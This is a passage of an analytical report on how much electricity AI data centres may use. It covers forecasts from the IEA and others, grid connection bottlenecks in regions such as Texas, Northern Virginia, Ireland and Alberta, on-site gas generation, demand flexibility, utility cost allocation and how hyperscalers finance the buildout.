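Chip shipments are the most solid evidence of how much electricity AI will use over the next year or two, because chipmakers plan production well ahead and their output limits how many new chips can be running. Multiplying shipments by rated power gives too high a figure if chips wait in storage for a building with power, or replace older ones that their owners switch off. It gives too low a figure if the count leaves out chips that companies such as Google design for themselves. Beyond the factories' current plans, shipments depend on how much AI people will pay for, so a longer forecast has to predict that demand too.

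Lists of planned sites extend further, but many of the sites will never open. According to the IEA, developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American data-centre projects designed to generate their own electricity from gas. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, identifies 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. That is roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the fastest-growing markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than current peak demand there, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). The lists can also be too short for later years, because they omit projects that haven't been proposed yet.

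Requests to utilities are the least reliable of the three. Suppose a developer wants one data centre and asks four utilities for 500 MW each, intending to build wherever it can connect first. The utilities' forecasts then add up to 2,000 MW of new demand. The developer builds one site and withdraws the other requests or stops answering. Its request included room to expand, so the site's peak is 400 MW. The average load is 300 MW, 15% of the total requested. Utilities often sign confidentiality agreements with developers, so they can't easily compare lists and remove the duplicates. The IEA adds that operators install servers gradually and often ask for more grid capacity than they need at first.

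Long-term forecasts also depend on assumptions about efficiency. In one case of the American government's model, the average power draw of servers falls by an extra 10% every three years after 2040, on top of past trends. This makes servers' electricity use in 2050 about 30% lower than it would otherwise be. The model projects exponential growth in the number of AI servers until at least 2040, but across its cases total American electricity use rises by only 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050, according to REGlobal's extract. That is slower than the growth of the last five years.

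### The IEA's 1,000 TWh

The IEA's November *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, twice the present level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Earlier projections were around 950 TWh. The new figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). This scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will keep all their pledges (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). The choice of scenario matters a great deal for coal plants and electric cars, but probably less for data centres, whose electricity use depends more on how many chips a few companies decide to buy.

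The projection is fairly cautious. Going from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years requires growth of 15.6% a year, slightly less than in 2025. The IEA expects a much sharper slowdown at AI-focused data centres. In the version that reaches 950 TWh, their electricity use triples by 2030, growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would rise more than sevenfold by 2030, from roughly 107–164 TWh to about 800–1,250 TWh.

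The IEA expects shortages to slow AI's growth. Memory for AI chips will be scarce until at least the end of 2027, and turbines, transformers and grid connections are hard to get. Most data-centre investment also now depends partly on borrowed money, and investors could stop lending if they lose confidence. These are good reasons to expect slower growth in the next few years, but there is less reason to expect it to stay slow, because manufacturers are investing to relieve the shortages and the IEA sees a chance of much higher demand after 2030.

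At 1,000 TWh a year, data centres would use about 3% of the world's electricity and account for about a tenth of the growth in electricity use from 2025 to 2030. The IEA forecasts that China alone will add about 2,600 TWh for all purposes. Aluminium smelting already uses roughly 1,000 TWh a year. Investors also seem to regard AI as a small part of energy demand. The IEA found that AI had not generally lifted energy companies' share prices since the launch of ChatGPT, because its demand is too small compared with the whole sector. Makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment were an exception.

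Mark Mills, an energy analyst, estimates that the United States needs 75–100 GW of new generating capacity. Plants with that capacity would produce about 660–880 TWh a year if they ran constantly at full power, or about 390–530 TWh at 60% of capacity. The second range is close to the 420 TWh that the IEA expects the United States to add for *all* uses by 2030, and about twice what it expects data centres to add. Some extra capacity is necessary because plants break down and demand has peaks. For data centres that generate their own electricity from gas, the IEA calculates that developers must install 30% to 70% more capacity than the site needs. Even so, Mills's range is easier to justify for the country's total growth than for AI alone, at least by 2030.

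### Comparing 1,000 TWh with 183 GW

The IEA's 1,000 TWh a year equals an average draw of 114 GW across the world's data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh, whose cost estimates appeared in the previous section, expects companies to complete 183 GW of data centres in the United States by 2032. If these ran continuously at full power, they would use about 1,600 TWh a year, well over the IEA's figure for the world.

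The difference is partly due to the date, because the IEA's projection is for 2030. If the capacity completed each year grows by 25% a year from 2025, about 104 of the 183 GW will be ready by the end of 2030. Data centres also run below full power. An average of 60% is a plausible guess, especially for new sites that are still filling up with servers.

| | GW | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 GW at full power | 183 | 1,600 |
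| Completed by the end of 2030, at full power | 104 | 910 |
| The same sites at 60% of full power | 62 | 550 |
| Increase in US data-centre use from 2025 to 2030, from IEA figures | 24 | 210 |

These adjustments remove most of the gap, but 550 TWh is still more than two and a half times 210. The two forecasts would match only if about 40 of the 104 GW were running in 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh already assumes that developers will never finish 43% of their planned projects, so this would take many more cancellations or long delays. The IEA's American figure also predates the increase to 1,000 TWh, but an extra 50 TWh worldwide wouldn't close the gap. The forecasts therefore differ on how much companies will build.

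Current spending fits the IEA's forecast better. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the roughly $440 billion that American companies are spending above the old trend in 2026 would pay for about 11 GW. Running at 60% of full power, 11 GW would use 58 TWh a year, compared with the 42 TWh a year that the IEA expects American data centres to add. Some of the money replaces old equipment, so the actual difference is smaller. Completing 183 GW in eight years would require an average of 23 GW a year, about twice what the 2026 spending can buy. Spending has been rising quickly, so 183 GW by 2032 is still possible, but it depends on several more years of rapid growth.

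Van Nieuwerburgh writes that the buildout would double the electricity consumption of the American residential sector. At 170,000 households for each 200 MW, 183 GW would match the electricity use of about 156 million households, more than the country has, if every data centre ran at full power all year. At 60% of full power, the equivalent is about 93 million households.

### The forecast of 1999 and the quiet decade after it

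Mills also made a bold forecast about computers in a 1999 *Forbes* article with Peter Huber. They estimated that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that computers of all kinds used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the country's electricity within ten years. The argument appealed to coal companies and some utilities, which stood to gain from higher demand.

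Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation item by item. Huber and Mills had assumed, for instance, that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, but measurements showed a small fraction of that. Koomey's group concluded that the estimate of the internet's electricity use was about eight times too high. Ten years later, data centres used about 2% of American electricity, and total electricity use had hardly grown. The forecast was wrong mainly because it started from too high an estimate of existing use. That error is less likely now, since utilities can see individual data centres drawing hundreds of megawatts.

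Later forecasts went wrong for a different reason. In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that American data centres could use more than 100 TWh of electricity a year by 2011. This was a sensible extrapolation, since their use had nearly doubled between 2000 and 2005. But according to the Center on Global Energy Policy, it grew by only 24% between 2005 and 2010. Use then rose by about 4% over the next four years, to no more than about 70 TWh in 2014.

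In a 2020 article in *Science*, Eric Masanet, Koomey and others estimated that the amount of computing in the world's data centres grew about six-and-a-half-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. The electricity needed for a given amount of computing therefore fell by about 20% a year, which offset most of the growth in computing.

Some of these savings were available only once. Companies moved their computing out of half-empty server rooms and into large data centres, where one machine could do the work of several. Operators also improved their cooling. Reducing the overhead ratio from 2.0 to 1.2 saves 40% of a site's electricity, but reducing it further to the theoretical minimum of 1.0 saves only 17% of what remains. The campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example is already at 1.2, so most future savings will have to come from chips and software.

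Efficiency gains soon stopped offsetting growth in demand for computing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres' share of American electricity use rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023. Most of that rise came before the largest AI sites opened, although servers with AI chips already accounted for a good part of it.

Short-range forecasts have a better record. In 2025, the EIA predicted that American electricity sales would grow by 2.2% that year and the next. The IEA estimates actual growth in 2025 at 2.1%, and its *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts close to 2% for 2026. Data centres take a year or more to build, so most of those opening next year are already under construction. Forecasts for 2030 are more like those of 1999 and 2007, because they depend on decisions companies have not yet made and on chips nobody has yet designed.

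### Jevons and the use of cheaper computing

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Better engines made steam power cheaper, so people would use it where it had previously cost too much. Economists call any such increase in use a rebound, and they call it the Jevons paradox if it is large enough to raise total energy use. Steam is a good example, since Britain burned far more coal as its engines became more efficient.

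The IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen by a factor of at least ten each year. Replacing every internet search with a simple AI text query would now use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But generating video, reasoning at length and working as an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than writing a short answer, and people increasingly use AI for these tasks.

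Electricity use at AI sites still rose by 50% in 2025. If the energy per task fell to a tenth, the sites must have done about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, so each user would account for about five times as much work, by asking for more or for harder things. This calculation is rough, because AI sites also train new models and efficiency has improved more for some tasks than for others. It suggests that demand is growing faster than efficiency, even though efficiency is improving much faster than in the 2010s.

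Whether this is the Jevons paradox depends on what caused the extra demand. Suppose that the price of a task falls in proportion to the energy it needs, and that each 1% fall in price leads people to buy about ε% more tasks. Total electricity use is then proportional to

(energy per task)^(1 − ε).

Greater efficiency reduces electricity use if ε is less than 1 and increases it if ε is more than 1. A tenfold gain in efficiency and a 50% rise in electricity use give an ε of about 1.18. But this estimate attributes all of the growth to lower prices, when people also used AI more because it got better and more of them had heard of it. The true ε could easily be below 1, in which case electricity use would have grown even more without the gains in efficiency.

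Electricity is also a small part of what AI costs. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a 200 MW campus running at full power would spend about $120 million a year on electricity. Its $5.6 billion of computing equipment, spread over five years, costs about $1.1 billion a year. Halving the electricity bill would therefore make AI only about 5% cheaper, too little to cause a large rebound. AI gets much cheaper when each chip does more work, which usually saves electricity as well. The rebound would happen even if electricity were free, because it comes mainly from the lower cost of computing.

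Over the next few years, while customers want more AI than data centres can supply, operators will keep their chips busy however efficient the models are. A model that needs half as much computing lets them serve more customers with the same chips, so the site's electricity use hardly changes. Total electricity use then depends mostly on how many data centres companies can finish and connect to the grid. Efficiency will start to limit electricity use only when supply catches up with demand. At that point, overestimating demand would leave some capacity idle.

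AI could also change energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI might raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It also estimates that known uses of AI, such as better control of industrial processes, could save 3% of global final energy consumption if companies adopted them widely. That is 13 exajoules, or about 3,600 TWh, several times what data centres are likely to use, though it includes fuels as well as electricity. This is a potential saving rather than a forecast, because it depends on companies overcoming obstacles such as poor data and a lack of skilled staff. Jevons's objection also applies, because a factory that spends less on energy can afford to produce more, which uses more energy.

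## Connecting AI data centres to the grid: evidence from sites and regions

Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, but as much as 20–30% in some of the states and cities where they cluster, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Electricity has to reach a particular site over particular lines, so spare capacity elsewhere in the country often doesn't help. About 65% of the data centres now under construction worldwide are in existing clusters.

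### A city's demand in a few buildings

A rack is a cabinet of computers about the size of a large refrigerator. Racks in older data centres drew 5 to 10 kW each, while Van Nieuwerburgh puts a modern AI rack at 80 to 120 kW or more. The 200 MW campus whose costs appeared earlier has about 167 MW for computing. That could power some 22,000 older racks at 7.5 kW each, spread over many buildings, but only about 1,170 of the racks in his cost estimate, which draw 142 kW each.

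At full power the campus uses as much electricity as about 170,000 American homes. Van Nieuwerburgh expects such sites to run close to full capacity around the clock, but the Electric Power Research Institute found that measured use at very large data centres averaged 75% of their grid connection capacity. At that level, the campus would use as much electricity as about 128,000 homes.

The campus is in one way easier to supply than the homes, because its demand is steadier. Households tend to use the most electricity at the same times, on hot afternoons and cold mornings. If each one needs 3 kW at those times, 170,000 homes need 510 MW, two and a half times the campus's maximum. A steady load makes fuller use of power stations and lines. But the campus is still near its maximum when everyone else's demand peaks, so the utility needs enough capacity to meet nearly all of that maximum.

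The bigger problem is how quickly developers want the power. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that a data centre takes two or three years to build, whereas a town of 170,000 homes grows over decades. A high-voltage line or a new substation takes roughly twice as long as a data centre. The UN Economic Commission for Europe similarly warns that in many regions companies are building data centres much faster than the grids to supply them (Global Issues, *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide*, 2026).

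Most of the largest sites are also near cities. The IEA examined 21 AI data centres in the United States with planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW, and found 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many of the sites will eventually use far more power than the nearby city.

### From request to supply

A grid connection starts with a load study. The developer asks for a certain number of megawatts at a site, and engineers simulate the network with that load added. They check whether anything would overload at peak demand, including when a line or transformer is out of service. The results depend on which earlier projects go ahead, so one withdrawal can force the engineers to repeat several studies.

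The utility then needs a substation, where transformers reduce the transmission lines' high voltage to a level the site can use. If the study showed that lines would overload, somebody has to strengthen them or build new ones, which requires permits and often land. The region also needs enough power stations to meet the higher peak demand, with some in reserve. These steps can overlap, so the opening date depends on the slowest one, not the sum of the waiting times below.

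| What the project needs | Typical wait | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre building | 1–2 years, or 2–3 years | IEA; O'Sullivan |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | IEA |
| High-voltage line or substation | About 4–6 years | O'Sullivan |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years or more | IEA |
| Complete grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places | IEA |

AI is only a partial cause of the shortages. American buyers ordered about 54 GW of gas turbines in 2025. Buyers elsewhere accounted for nearly 60% of the market, which implies world orders of roughly 130 GW, while the leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year. Only about a tenth of the American orders, or around 4% of the world total, were directly for data centres. Utilities in states with many data centres ordered more because of them, but orders also rose sharply in states with few. Some buyers also ordered early because they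 feared longer waits later.

IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, including solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as data centres. Power stations and large customers need similar studies from the same engineers, so each group delays the other.

Some delays come from local opposition rather than equipment shortages. In the second quarter of 2025, such opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion, according to a count cited by the IEA.

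### Texas, Virginia, Ireland and Alberta

Planned data centres far exceed what the grid can now support in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, according to the IEA's November 2026 outlook, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

**Texas** has the most dramatic figures. In December 2024, large customers, about three-quarters of them data centres, were asking the state's main grid operator for 63 GW. Requests rose to 130 GW by April 2025 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The grid's record demand is 85 GW. Traders don't seem to believe that most of this will be built. In March 2026, Texas electricity prices for delivery through 2030 were fairly flat, which suggests that traders expected supply to keep up. Prices for distant years are an imperfect guide because few people trade that far ahead. A 2025 Texas law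 makes large customers pay for studies and disclose duplicate requests.

**Northern Virginia** has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and nearly all the projects planned in the area are in or next to it. In September 2025, Dominion Energy, the main utility, was handling data-centre requests for about 47 GW, roughly twice the peak demand on its system. It had signed electricity service contracts for only about 10 GW of this. In 2024, Dominion had told developers that the largest new sites could wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

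Data centres can also endanger a grid by disconnecting from it suddenly. In July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their backup supplies almost at once. The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand in under two minutes, and its operators had to cut generation quickly to control the voltage. One factory disconnecting would have little effect, but dozens of similar data centres can react to a fault in the same way.

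Data centres use a larger share of electricity in **Ireland** than in any other country. Its 121 data centres use 20% of the country's electricity, according to The Irish Times' *Power-hungry data centres fuel increasingly fractious debate about squeezed national grid* (2026). Together they average less than 1 GW, so one of the larger American campuses could eventually use more than all of them. Ireland shows that a country can run with a much higher share than America's, but the grid operator has severely restricted new connections around Dublin, and the IEA reports that new large users increasingly have to locate alongside power generation. Many of the data centres predate the AI boom, so Ireland is evidence about data centres in general.

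**Alberta**, in Canada, tried to attract data centres and received requests to connect 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand. In response, the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

These places are among the most strained in the world, so they are weak evidence about a typical grid. Adding their queues together would count some data centres more than once. The signed contracts in Virginia and the limit in Alberta are better evidence of a shortage than the widely reported totals.

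### Generating power on site

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can install its own generators, as many early electrified factories did. In 2024, the AI company xAI opened a data centre in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, about four months after starting work. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power it needed, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines. Environmental campaigners counted 35 in spring 2025, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. A new substation began supplying 150 MW that May, and in July xAI obtained a permit to keep 15 turbines. The turbines got the site running years earlier than a large grid connection would have, but campaigners objected that xAI had operated them without permits and polluted nearby neighbourhoods.

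Other projects have gone less well. Fermi America planned a 17 GW site near Amarillo, Texas, the largest data centre anyone has proposed. In April 2026 the company had no tenant, buildings or chief executive, according to Energy Central, though it had recently raised $746 million from investors. Only about 5% of the on-site power capacity that the IEA tracks by satellite was complete or nearly complete in February 2026, the same share as a year earlier.

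Reliability is the main technical difficulty. Data centres usually aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time, because of breakdowns and maintenance. Suppose that a data centre needs 1 GW, or ten turbines of 100 MW, and that each turbine is available 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that fewer than ten are working gives the expected shortage:

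| Turbines installed | Total capacity | Time with less than 1 GW available |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | About 3,500 hours a year |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 27 hours a year |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 28 minutes a year |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes a year |

The site therefore needs about 60% more capacity than it uses, which is within the IEA's range of 30% to 70%. Even then, all 16 turbines may depend on one gas pipeline. A grid can be just as reliable with much less spare capacity per customer, because thousands of customers share it.

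AI data centres also change their demand too fast for turbines to follow. In one documented case, a block of computers training a model increased its demand from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical turbine derived from a jet engine takes about five minutes to start and reach full output, and can then change its output by about half its capacity per minute. On-site plants therefore need batteries or similar equipment to cover the difference between demand and turbine output.

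All this makes on-site power expensive. The IEA puts its cost at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60. For the 200 MW campus running at full power, paying $200 instead of $70 would add about $230 million a year. The computing equipment costs about $1.1 billion a year over five years, so the extra expense could be worth paying to open a year or two sooner, but it is harder to justify permanently.

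Gas turbines are scarce too, so a developer who orders new ones may wait as long for them as for a grid connection. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to cover only 6% to 13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity by 2030, so most new data centres will still need a grid connection.

### Using less at peak hours

Grid companies build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. If data centres used less electricity during those hours, the existing system could supply more of them. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how many more it could supply.

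They took nine years of hourly demand from 22 grid regions, which together cover about 95% of American peak demand. To each region they added a constant new load and assumed that total demand must never exceed the region's existing summer or winter peak. Whenever it would have, they cut the new load by just enough to stay below the limit. They then calculated

curtailment rate = electricity the new load gave up ÷ electricity it would have used at full power all year

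and increased the new load until this rate reached a chosen level. At a rate of 0.25%, the existing system could take 76 GW of new demand, about a tenth of the country's peak. At 0.5% it could take 98 GW, and at 1% it could take 126 GW.

A rate of 0.25% is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. The cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours, so the average cut would be about a quarter of the load. In 88% of those hours, the new customers would keep at least half their power. The average interruption would last less than two hours.

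These numbers are large compared with the IEA's projection that American data centres will draw an average of only about 24 GW more in 2030 than in 2025. But Norris and colleagues assumed that electricity could flow freely within each region, so their result covers power stations and not transmission. A region with plenty of spare generation may still have no spare capacity on particular lines, such as those into Northern Virginia. They also assumed that each region could meet its usual peak demand at any time of year, although operators take power stations out of service for maintenance in the milder months. The 76 GW is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much new demand flexibility could accommodate without new power stations.

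A common objection is that nobody who has spent billions of dollars on chips will switch them off, and this is right when the only gain is a lower electricity bill. The campus's computing equipment costs about $640 for every megawatt-hour the site could use, so it would make no sense to idle it to save about $70 of electricity. The objection is mostly wrong when cutting use gets the site a faster connection. Losing 0.25% of the equipment's $1.1 billion annual cost comes to $2.8 million a year, or $14 million over five years, which is easily worthwhile if accepting those cuts lets the operator open a year earlier.

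A field test in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025 showed that the cuts are technically possible. The start-up Emerald AI, working with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility, used software to slow or pause jobs that could wait. A group of 256 chips used 25% less power for three hours during peak demand, while urgent jobs still met their performance targets. This matches the average cut in the Duke study, but a minority of hours would require cuts of more than half. The test was also far smaller than the 200 MW campus, which would hold about 84,000 chips and whose customers might all want answers during the same heatwave. Emerald AI also had an interest in the test succeeding because it sells the software.

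Commercial agreements are better evidence that companies are willing to reduce their data centres' power use when the grid is strained. In August 2025, Google agreed with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce some of its AI work when demand on their grids is high. Google runs many data centres and can move work between them. A company that rents out a single site has less freedom, because its contracts may promise customers uninterrupted computing.

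Batteries would let an operator draw less power from the grid without slowing any chips. Four hours of storage for the whole campus is 800 MWh. At an assumed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $200 million, or about 2.4% of the cost of the campus. Four hours would cover most of the interruptions in the Duke study, but not a cold spell in which the grid is short of power for days and can't recharge the battery. The IEA expects battery storage at data centres, apart from short-term backup systems, to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to 20–25 GW in 2030.

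Customers will accept cuts only if grid companies offer something in return. Some now offer flexible connections, which let a customer connect sooner if it agrees to use less power at certain times. The IEA estimates that these connections and better technology on existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the 2,500 GW of projects now waiting worldwide. That figure includes solar and wind farms, so it isn't an estimate of how many data centres could connect.

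### Who pays for the upgrades

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on how much the utility has to build for it. Lines and power stations cost about the same to own however much electricity flows through them. Suppose a utility has $500 million a year in these fixed costs and sells 10 TWh of electricity a year, so customers pay $50 per megawatt-hour towards them. A large data centre would add 2 TWh a year to those sales.

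| What happens | Fixed costs a year | Sales | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $500m | 10 TWh | $50 |
| It uses spare capacity | $500m | 12 TWh | $42 |
| The utility spends another $200m a year on it | $700m | 12 TWh | $58 |
| The utility spends the money, but the data centre never opens | $700m | 10 TWh | $70 |

The IEA found no clear link between growth in electricity demand and changes in retail prices across American states from 2019 to 2024. This is good evidence that data centres do not always raise bills. But state averages can hide local increases, and the figures stop just before the best-known increase took effect.

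That increase was in the PJM region, which covers Northern Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. PJM holds auctions in which power companies promise to have capacity available in a future year, and customers pay for it through their bills. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. It then reached PJM's cap of about $330 in both of the next two auctions.

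The region's independent market monitor recalculated the first of these expensive auctions as if there were no data centres. It attributed $9.3 billion to them, 63% of the auction's total cost. For a household that needs 3 kW at peak times, the rise from $29 to $270 adds about $22 a month. At 63% of the new price, data centres would account for about $15 a month. Some households pay much less because their utilities own power stations and don't buy all their capacity at the auction price.

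Some of that money paid for data centres that did not exist. PJM's forecasts may have included duplicate or speculative requests, and its latest forecast of demand in 2026 was lower than the one it made a year earlier. Delays in connecting new power stations and changes to PJM's own rules also raised prices. The auctions are therefore strong evidence that expected demand from data centres can raise household bills quickly, but they are a poor guide to what those data centres will cost once supply has had time to respond.

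Ohio has tried to make large users bear more of the risk. Since 2025, a new data centre that wants more than 25 MW from the utility AEP Ohio has had to pay for at least 85% of the power it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. The rule protects other customers from the risk in the last row of the table. It also put off speculative developers who would not commit to paying. Requests fell by more than half after it took effect, from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

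The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between American states, is also changing the rules. In December 2025 it found PJM's rules for customers located beside power stations unjust and unreasonable, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Locating a data centre beside a power station can shift costs onto other customers. If it takes the output of an existing station, less electricity is left for everyone else, and if it draws little from the grid, it may pay little towards the grid's upkeep.

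In a separate proceeding, *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, FERC considered rules for connecting any customer that needs more than 20 MW. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 FERC opened new cases against the regional grid operators it regulates. American Action Forum's *FERC data center orders accelerate grid connection* counts six orders, with deadlines of 30 and 60 days, and estimates that an ordinary national rule would have taken two to five years. The orders direct the operators to protect other customers but don't set a single national tariff, according to Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026). They could shorten the studies and paperwork, but not the wait for a transformer.

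Companies and utilities were already arguing about the terms that summer. According to Utility Dive (2026), Microsoft told FERC that agreements for its planned data centres in Wisconsin failed to protect ratepayers, and a developer in Illinois accused the local utility of using its monopoly to block a project.

### Early electrification or an old network?

Connecting AI data centres to the grid differs from early electrification in important ways. In the 1900s, electricity was getting cheaper and utilities looked for factories to buy it. Now customers have to look for a utility that can supply them, and in crowded regions each new customer can make power more expensive for the rest. Early electrification also brought power to people who had never had it, whereas a new line to a data centre mostly adds one very large customer to a network that already reaches everyone.

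Most of the delays come from the ordinary problems of expanding an old network after years of flat demand. Wind farms, batteries and factories wait in the same queues, and buyers with no connection to AI have ordered most of the turbines. AI requests are unusual in their size and in how soon developers want them met. Texas could become an exception, because if developers built even a third of what they have requested there, the state would need to nearly double its peak supply, an expansion on the scale of electrification.

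A long wait for power is evidence that AI depends on energy infrastructure, but not that it is a general-purpose technology. Local cases also can't show how much a power shortage holds AI back. A developer that Alberta or Dublin turns away may build in another country and serve the same customers over the internet, so the world's supply of computing may hardly change.

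## Paying for the infrastructure: finance, returns and past overbuilding

American railway and telecom companies borrowed much of the money for their networks, and many went bankrupt when customers arrived more slowly than expected. The companies behind most of the AI buildout started from a stronger position because they could spend large profits from advertising, software and online shopping, but they are now spending those profits about as fast as they earn them.

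### From cash to borrowed money

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are the five largest American hyperscalers, the companies that run computing at the largest scale. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that their capital expenditure of more than $800 billion in 2026 will for the first time exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before such spending.

The companies have little cash left after capital expenditure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the group without Oracle spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Over twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive, but it fell to $62 billion from $209 billion a year earlier. Part of Alphabet's shortfall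 came from a European fine and a build-up of inventory. But the companies have said that they will spend more in 2027, so they will need more outside funding.

Hyperscalers can sell bonds, as large companies usually do, or let somebody else borrow. In one arrangement, a developer borrows to build a data centre, and lenders accept the risk because a hyperscaler has promised to pay rent. In another, a joint venture, the hyperscaler keeps a minority share and outside investors own the rest. Much of the lending comes from private credit funds, which negotiate loans directly with borrowers. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outsiders will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion the hyperscalers' expansion needs from 2025 to 2028, including about $800 billion of private credit.

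Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) give much lower figures in *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin. They put private credit funds' loans to AI-related companies at just over $200 billion and expect $300–600 billion by 2030. Morgan Stanley probably counts more kinds of lender.

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes what the Federal Reserve found about data centre financing in its November 2026 financial stability report. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Seven large technology companies had also made over $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt. More than $1 trillion of this was rent on leases that had not yet started. The rest was guarantees and contracts that oblige a company to pay for goods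 or services even if it no longer wants them.

The Federal Reserve warns that these promises are not equivalent to $3 trillion of debt. Rent of $50 billion a year for twenty years adds up to $1 trillion, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth about $570 billion today. Many of the purchase contracts are for chips that will count as capital expenditure on delivery, so adding them to forecasts of future spending would count the same money twice. The promises do limit how far a hyperscaler can cut spending if demand disappoints, because it can cancel next year's plans but not the leases it has signed.

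Oracle is the most exposed of the five. It has about $260 billion of leases that have not started, with terms of 15 to 19 years, and has warned that they may not match its customer contracts, according to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026). If a customer leaves after five years, Oracle still owes ten or more years of rent.

### Hyperion: who owns, who borrows and who loses

Meta made such a deal for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. It began the project alone, then in October 2025 moved it into a joint venture, of which it owns 20% and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80%. Meta (2025) put the cost of the buildings, power, cooling and connections at about $27 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus, scaled up to Hyperion's 2 GW, would need $26 billion for its buildings and power supply, which is close to Meta's figure. Computing equipment at that scale would cost another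 $56 billion, which this deal does not cover.

Nearly all the money is borrowed. Beignet, a company that holds Blue Owl's stake, sold $27 billion of bonds. Blue Owl's funds put in about $2.5 billion of their own according to Van Nieuwerburgh, or $3 billion according to 李's *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*. Meta mentions a cash contribution of $7 billion, but some of that probably came from the bonds. Debt therefore makes up about 90% of the project's value, compared with 25% on Meta's own books.

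Meta will rent the whole campus for four years from 2029 and can renew four times, up to 2049, when the bonds mature. Lenders would normally hesitate to make such a long loan against a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. The guarantee lasts 16 years, until the final renewal date in 2045. If Meta renews then, it owes rent until the bonds mature.

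To see who would lose, suppose that Meta leaves when $20 billion of debt remains. The guaranteed minimum is also $20 billion, and Meta's payment can't exceed $15 billion. (These amounts are invented.)

| The campus sells for | Meta pays under the guarantee | Lenders receive | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24bn | Nothing | $20bn | $4bn |
| $12bn | $8bn | $20bn | Nothing |
| $3bn | $15bn | $18bn | Nothing |

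Blue Owl's investors lose money first, but they have little at stake. Meta's shareholders bear most of a large loss. Lenders lose money only if the campus becomes almost worthless or Meta can't pay. Both could happen in the same slump, although Meta's advertising business makes this less likely than it would be for a company that sold only AI.

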